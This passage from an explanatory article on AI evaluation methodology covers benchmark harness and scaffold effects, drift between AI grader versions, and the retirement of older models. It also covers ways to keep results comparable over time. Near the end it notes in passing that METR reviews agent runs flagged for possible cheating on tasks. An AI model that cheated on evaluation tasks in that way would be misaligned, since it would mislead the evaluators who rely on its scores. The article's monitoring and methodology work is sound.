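Even the Standard scores are comparable only back to about June 2026, when ARC Prize rewrote the system prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward from one action to the next. ARC Prize announced in the thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it would not re-test the six models it had already run, because of the cost. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 0.5%, were therefore tested with a prompt that gave them less encouragement to use the only form of memory available. Their scores were probably too low for the prompt change to affect the overall results, but nobody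 has checked.

#### What the missing runs would show

Setting out the scores at maximum effort in a grid shows where a re-run would help.

| Semi-private games | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If Sol's score on these games also tripled with better memory, it would reach about 22%, and Astra's lead on the Provider Adapter would be about 76 points. Astra would then have gained more percentage points from better memory than Sol did. If Sol reached 60%, Astra's lead would shrink to 39 points, and much of Astra's apparent progress over Sol would depend on the Standard harness's poor memory.

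OpenAI's result on the public games can't resolve this. ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the semi-private ones, yet Sol scored higher on the public games with the official harness. The comparison implied by The Decoder's headline, between Sol's 38.3% and Opus 5's 30.2%, has the same weakness because the two models played different games on different harnesses.

Old models are also more informative than new ones on the Provider Adapter. All six of Astra's scores there are above 96%, so a stronger successor could hardly improve on them. Models from early 2026 would probably still have room to improve, and testing them would show whether better memory helps every model or mainly those trained to use it.

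With a third harness, built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW. If that harness contains no knowledge of the games, the earlier test badly underestimated Opus 5, but if it does, the result partly reflects the designers' ingenuity. The designers' contribution can be large. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

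It is harder to separate a model's ability from the help of its tools when the model makes the tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own programs for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how guards would move, but it needed the sandbox to run them. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with human scores because its human players had no such help.

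### Identical settings or best effort for each model

ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, while METR tries to find a suitable scaffold for each model. Both policies are defensible, but they can produce different trends from the same models.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator measures the time horizons of two models, released a year apart, on two scaffolds. Scaffold A is a simple loop. Scaffold B relies on long plans and a complicated tool-call format that the newer model has learned to use and the older one often gets wrong.

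| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| New model | 80 minutes | 160 minutes |

With scaffold A for both models, the horizon doubled in 12 months. With scaffold B for both, it rose eightfold over the same period, doubling every 4 months. If each model gets its better scaffold, A for the old model and B for the new one, the horizon rises from 40 to 160 minutes, doubling every 6 months.

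The identical-settings results show only how the models compare in those conditions. Reporting only the result for B understates the old model and exaggerates progress. The best-effort result is closer to what each model can do, which matters more for safety, but the comparison is fair only if both models get equal effort. A developer may spend months tuning a scaffold for a new model but reuse a two-year-old score for the old one. If an evaluator later finds a scaffold that raises the old model's result to 60 minutes, the best-effort doubling time lengthens from 6 months to about 8.5 months, even though the new model's result stays the same.

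In preliminary runs, METR found that Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so models released within months of each other may do best with different scaffolds. Identical settings can also favour one provider by accident. Part of the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol concerned whether ARC Prize had accessed it through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

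An older model's reported score can change even within a single launch announcement. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's page on Astra and found that Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of offensive security skills, had changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol, and OpenAI told Fortune it was considering going back to the lower score. Which score is fair depends on whether readers want to know what the model can do or what customers could buy.

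An evaluator with enough money can avoid choosing between the policies by running a few older models on both scaffolds and publishing all the results. ARC Prize plans to report clearly labeled results from both harnesses from now on. That will help with future models, but it won't supply the missing results for older ones.

### AI graders as instruments that drift

Evaluators replace AI graders when newer versions come out, and a new grader can change a trend as much as a new scaffold can. Suppose the old grader gives an old model's answers an average of 60 points, and the new grader gives a new model's answers an average of 70. Before announcing a 10-point gain, the evaluators can have the new grader score the old model's stored answers. If those answers now average 73, the new model scores 3 points lower than the old one on the same grader.

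The stored answers serve as the panel here because they cannot change and both the old and new graders can score them. The comparison also requires either the old grader or its original scores for the same answers.

#### Severity in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran this kind of check on student essays. Twelve AI graders from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, using the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each grader normally scored each essay three times. The graders included five pairs of older and newer versions, among them successive releases of Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama.

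He measured severity, a grader's general tendency to give low or high marks. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient of the twelve graders differed by 219 points in average severity. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves them in the same order.

All five version changes shifted severity by more than chance would explain. The largest shift was 133 points, or 13% of the scale, so a school that made that change between two equally good year groups would have seen scores fall by 133 points. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five cases, so a school that kept checking it on human-scored essays would have had some warning. Sunkavalli had expected the shifts to be "silent", leaving agreement unchanged.

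Having both versions of the grader score the same fixed essays takes fewer resources and can also warn of a shift. This caught four of the five shifts with only 20 essays, because differences in essay quality cancel out when both versions score the same essays. Detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100. Scoring each essay repeatedly doesn't replace this check, since it makes a grader's average more stable but not more accurate.

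Sunkavalli also removed most of the average shift by calibrating each version against human scores, which cut the false decline from 133 points to 0.1, but the graders' scores for individual essays still differed. All the graders ran on one commercial platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes in how the platform served the models. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English rounds, so that grader has no English scores.

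#### When a change in the average is the wrong thing to check

A shift in severity is the easiest change to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader with a formula that separates it from two worse ones:

s = g(w·z + b)

Here z stands for the grader's assessments of an answer on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight given to each criterion, b is the grader's overall leniency, and g converts the total into a score. If only b changes, the answers keep their order and a conversion formula can correct the scores. If w changes, some answers swap places, and no formula based on the old score alone can predict which. If g becomes nearly flat, good and bad answers get the same score.

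In the linking equation, a change in b mostly moves the intercept, a change in w adds scatter around the line, and a flat g brings the slope close to zero.

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight graders score the same fixed set of research proposals, which were derived from machine learning conference submissions. The table gives the results for proposals not chosen for their flaws. Changes in the average score are in standard deviations of the scores.

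| Grader change | Change in average | Top 30% replaced | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The newer Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. On code reviews, it was more lenient than its predecessor but still separated good work from bad.

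Checking only the average would have caught the Mistral change but suggested the wrong fix, because adding a constant to identical scores leaves them identical. It would have missed most of the change in Gemma's scores, whose average barely moved while 39% of the top group changed. Some of that turnover is ordinary noise from scoring twice, but a single conversion formula removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals.

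Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 grading calls before a new version of a grader scores anything important. The evaluator first checks whether the scores have bunched together and, if they have, withholds the new version. Next, the evaluator checks whether the order has changed by more than it does between repeat runs of the same version, and if so re-scores old answers. Last, the evaluator checks whether the average has moved, and if so calibrates the new version. Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, although the rule then gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial graders.

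The fixed answers should come from the benchmark that the grader will score. Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a special set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, almost three times its shift on ordinary proposals. An evaluator should also store answers from both weak and strong models. Otherwise a grader could become harsher towards weak answers and compress or stretch the trend before anyone noticed.

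### Elicitation gains as a reason to reassess

A developer that assesses a model only once, before release, will miss whatever people learn to do with it afterwards. The 2023 first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

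The 2024 version made accumulated elicitation gains a separate trigger for reassessment. Anthropic would carry out a new comprehensive assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning either that effective compute had risen fourfold or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic said it counted elicitation gains in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure them.

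Re-running an older model with current methods would show how much those methods change its score. The cases above suggest that elapsed time is a poor guide to this. Months of commercial work on Claude Code and Codex produced no detectable gain for GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, while two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

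Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from Anthropic's models. A Risk Report can account for elicitation gains only if it includes recent results for models already in use, because release-day scores were measured with the tools available at the time.

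## Keeping older models available, and what re-running them costs

Evaluators can lose an old model from a panel if the provider withdraws it or serves a different model under the same name. They can also lose a model that is still available if it can't use the tools a new test requires.

### Withdrawal by the provider

METR only just managed to run GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on its new tasks. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 6 June 2025 for GPT-4-32k-0314 and 28 July 2025 for o1-preview. Unless METR had special access, it must have finished those runs at least six to eight months before it published the new suite in January 2026.

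Most of the other models that link METR's two suites have since also been withdrawn from their developers' APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model. The table covers the seven models that have horizons on both suites in METR's January table, and shows when each leaves its developer's API.

| | Released | API access ends | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
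| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | March or October 2026 | 29 or 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | already retired | under 24 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | still available | |

The OpenAI dates come from the company's own schedules, one of which lists two different dates for GPT-4 1106. The Opus 4 date comes from *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a customer notice from Make, a software automation company. *Anthropic models*, a third-party tracker, gives the status of the other two Claude models.

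By the end of 2026, only Claude Opus 4.5 will be left. People with ordinary access can already no longer run some useful experiments. For example, running GPT-4 1106 on both of METR's software frameworks would show how much of the 57% fall in its time horizon came from the change of software, but OpenAI no longer offers the model.

A closed model's lifetime is hard to predict. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lasted about eight months and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI labelled a preview, lasted less than five. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. In October 2026, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both look like generally available models. GPT-4o's last general-purpose snapshots shut down on 14 January 2027, and HELM Safety will then lose one of its two AI graders.

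Evaluators may still be able to use a model through the API after it is retired from a chat app. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but stayed in the API. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which could help an evaluator with a large budget.

#### Preserved weights

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, or parameters, of its retired models. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex, and acknowledges that retirements limit research. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

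Preserving a model makes a later re-run possible, but it doesn't give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that requests to retired models will fail. An outside evaluator who wants a retired Claude model in a panel therefore needs Anthropic to arrange special access or run the test itself. If Anthropic runs the test, the evaluator has to trust its account of the conditions.

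When Anthropic retires a model, it already interviews the model about its retirement and keeps the transcript with an analysis of the model's deployment, as a counterpart to the assessments made before release. A final run on current capability tests would fit into that process, and outside evaluators could use the results without access to the weights.

### A different model behind the same name

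A model name without a date is usually an alias, which the provider can switch to a newer snapshot. By 2026, for instance, "gpt-4" referred to GPT-4 0613, the snapshot from June 2023. An evaluator who used an alias before and after such a switch would have recorded results from two different models under the same name.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured how much two such snapshots can differ. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%.

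Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that much of the decline came from the questions and the grading. In that version of the paper, all 500 test numbers were prime. In the newsletter's test of 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. Each version tended to give the same answer whether or not the number was prime, so a test containing only primes favoured the March version.

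The revised paper, the source of the figures above, adds 500 composite numbers, and the March version of GPT-4 identified about 70% of them correctly. These composites were easier than the newsletter's, which helps explain why the two results seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the whole test, the same as GPT-4. The newsletter had removed numbers with small factors to block this shortcut. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut, but it means the 84% is poor evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

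The result for programming depends even more on the grading. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the automatic judge could not run. The original grading therefore showed a 42-point decline from March to June. When Chen and colleagues stripped everything except the code from the same stored answers and graded them again, the success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

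These criticisms weaken the claim that GPT-4 lost ability, but the newsletter accepts that the models' behaviour changed a lot. That is still a problem for evaluators, because tests record behaviour. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

The same paper contains a simple way to check for a silent change. GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed on 27% of questions between March and June. Some of that could have been ordinary randomness, so Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, both far below 27%. An evaluator can check any panel model the same way by saving its answers to a fixed set of questions, sending the questions again before each re-run, and comparing how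 many answers changed with how many differ between two runs on the same day.

### Old models and new tools

An old model can also be of little use even if it is still available and unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a standard agent framework that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. The March version matched the reference answer on 1.2% of questions and the June version on 37.8%. In one case, the March version found the correct answer but didn't write it in the format the framework required, so the framework returned an error. If that happened often, the 1.2% mostly measures how well the model followed the format.

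When a scaffold would need major changes to suit an old model, as METR found with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, evaluators can write an adapter that translates between the model and the new tools. The adapter then becomes part of what they are testing, so they should check it on a model that can work with or without it. If that model scores the same either way, they have some reason to trust the old model's result.

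Benchmark maintainers sometimes drop models that can still be run. According to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), Android Bench, which tests models on Android programming, launched in March 2026. Its maintainers added GPT-5.3-Codex in April and archived it in June. On 8 July, they switched to a new evaluation framework and archived several more models, including the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. OpenAI will offer GPT-5.3-Codex until April 2027, and anyone can download GPT OSS. If the maintainers didn't first run these models on the new framework, they missed a cheap chance to measure how it affects scores.

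### Open-weight models as permanent members

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model can still run it ten years later, even if its developer has withdrawn it, and can use a checksum recorded at download to confirm that the files haven't changed. This makes open-weight models the natural core of a panel that has to last through several revisions of a test.

Open-weight models have usually trailed the strongest closed models, so a panel of only open-weight models would mostly cover the lower part of the scale. Evaluators would then have to extrapolate the link to the frontier models they care about most. Adding closed models near the frontier helps, but evaluators must keep replacing them as providers withdraw them.

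The other drawback is that the same weights can give different results on different hosts. Many evaluators rent access to open-weight models instead of buying the hardware. Hosts may store the weights at lower precision to save memory, format conversations differently, or set a shorter input limit. METR looks for a host with "stable, correct inference" that also promises not to retain any data, because many of its tasks are private. An evaluator should therefore save the software version, numerical precision, conversation format and settings along with the weights. Even then, answers may vary. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites research that found differences between runs with the same random seed and with sampling randomness set to zero.

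### What a re-run costs

METR launches six runs per task, or about 1,000 per model. In theory these could finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating. Staff time is therefore a large part of the cost, and cheaper computing doesn't reduce it.

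At that pace, 14 models would take 14 to 28 weeks if METR evaluated them one after another. The 31 shared models that Costa estimated for a reasonably precise link would take 31 to 62 weeks, longer than OpenAI's standard notice period. The work could take much less time, because teams can evaluate several models at once and already know how to set up the older ones. Still, a preview model with two weeks' notice might become unavailable before METR finished evaluating it.

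Computing can also be expensive. Wu and colleagues cite $9,337 in API charges for a single HELM evaluation. Old models don't necessarily get cheaper. OpenAI's last listed price for GPT-4-32k was $60 per million input tokens and $120 per million output tokens. An agent usually rereads its whole history at every step, so one run might use 200,000 input tokens. At GPT-4-32k's price, 1,000 such runs would cost $12,000 before counting output.

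### Adding questions or models without running every pair

When a benchmark grows, the obvious way to keep it complete is to run every model on every new question and every new model on every old question. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, developed a cheaper method called Sort & Search. It starts from a stored table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. To add a model, the evaluator does the following:

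1. Count how many stored models answered each question correctly, and sort the questions from easiest to hardest.
2. Run the new model on a small sample of questions, evenly spaced along that order.
3. Find the cut-off that best separates the model's correct answers from its wrong ones.
4. Predict that the model would answer every question on the easy side of the cut-off correctly and every question on the hard side wrongly.

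The cut-off is easy to find by adding 1 for each correct answer and subtracting 1 for each wrong one, moving from easy to hard. It goes where the running total peaks. Suppose a model answers ten sampled questions with these results:

| Question, easy to hard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
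| Running total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The total peaks after the fifth question, so the evaluator predicts that the model would pass the easier half of the whole benchmark. In the sample, this prediction gives the right overall score of 50% but the wrong results for questions 2 and 8. Prabhu and colleagues therefore count errors question by question.

Adding a question works the same way with rows and columns swapped. The evaluator sorts the stored models from weakest to strongest, runs an evenly spaced sample of them on the new question, and finds the point where models start to pass. The evaluator then uses this cut-off to predict results for the other models. The evaluator needs fewer working models this way, but still needs some. If none of the weak models can still be run, the evaluator can't find the cut-off for an easy question.

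#### Savings and errors

Prabhu and colleagues tested the method on two image collections, with 1.69 million and 1.98 million test images. They used 31,250 image classifiers for one collection and 167 for the other. Evaluating new models on about 2,000 images each, instead of all of them, cut the computing time from 180 days to 5 hours on a single graphics processor.

With only 100 images per new model, the predictions were wrong for 15% to 17% of individual images. For new questions, running 64 of the 31,250 models was enough to bring the error below 15%. Using 10 models instead of 50 for the initial sorting raised the error by only about 2 percentage points, so that step doesn't need a large panel.

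Between 100 and 1,000 images are enough to find nearly the best cut-off, and testing more helps little. Almost all the remaining error comes from assuming that the same questions are hard for every model. This assumption fails for a model that is strong at coding and weak at general knowledge, and no cut-off can describe such a model well.

The savings would be much smaller for agents. METR's suite has 228 tasks, so a sample of 100 would still be almost half of it. Agents also pass a task on some attempts and fail it on others, so one attempt per task would make the table noisy. Prabhu and colleagues expect the method to extend to language models but didn't test it on them.

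### When predictions from old results fail

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) studies a related shortcut for language models. They choose a small set of informative questions and use older models' results to learn how scores on that set predict scores on the full benchmark. With 30 older models and 5% of the questions, their method predicts scores more accurately than earlier methods. With very few older models, it can't reliably identify the informative questions, and using a broadly representative set instead gives smaller errors.

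A more serious problem for anyone tracking progress is that the predictions tend to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, as Bowyer and colleagues found. They advise against using the selected questions for models much better or worse than those in the original group, and a new frontier model is often much better. If the method predicts 85% for a new model whose true score is 90%, and 35% for an old model whose true score is 30%, the measured gain shrinks from 60 points to 50, and progress would look slower than it was.

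Wu and colleagues avoid this bias by using old results only to guide the evaluation. Their method predicts the new model's chance of success on every question, chooses which questions to ask, and corrects the prediction with the actual answers. In the simplest case, where every question is equally likely to be chosen, the estimate is

estimated score = average prediction for all questions + average of (result − prediction) for the questions asked

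If the predictions average 60%, and the model does 8 points better than predicted on the questions asked, the estimate is 68%. If some questions are more likely to be chosen than others, the method compensates by giving their results less weight. The estimate is unbiased even if the new model is nothing like the old ones. Poor predictions widen the confidence interval, but with enough questions the interval still contains the true score at the stated rate.

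This reliability limits the savings. At best, the method needed a fifth as many questions as random sampling for an equally narrow interval, a far smaller reduction than the one Prabhu and colleagues report for images. The guarantee also holds only for large samples, so it is of little use for a suite with a couple of hundred tasks. A completely new test has no old results for the method to use, so some models have to answer all its questions first. If the test has to be linked to an earlier one, some of these should be older models.

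### Running models before they disappear

Providers announce when they will retire a model, so evaluators can prepare. OpenAI's model list includes a shutdown date that a program can check. When a date appears, the evaluator can run the model on whatever draft of the next test exists, as METR did with o1-preview. Draft tasks will change before release, so it makes sense to run more of them than the final test is likely to need. If new software is nearly ready too, running even a small sample of tasks on both the old and new versions would help separate the software's effect later.

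The evaluator should store the full answers, along with the prompts, tool outputs and settings, rather than just a pass or fail for each task, so that anyone can re-score them later. The evaluator should also keep these records somewhere they control. OpenAI is closing its Evals platform on 30 November 2026, and an evaluator who kept the only copy of a test there could lose it. Publishing the transcripts of a private test, however, would reveal its questions.

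Re-scoring old transcripts can't replace re-running the model when an evaluation adds harder tasks or new tools. Even a small change to a tool can make the rest of an agent's transcript useless, because the model might have acted differently after seeing a different output.

The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 involved both saved answers and new runs. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and answers, so anyone can still strip the formatting from the June version's programs and grade them again. Narayanan and Kapoor's test with composite numbers needed new answers from the models. OpenAI has since shut down all four snapshots, so nobody with ordinary access can repeat that test.
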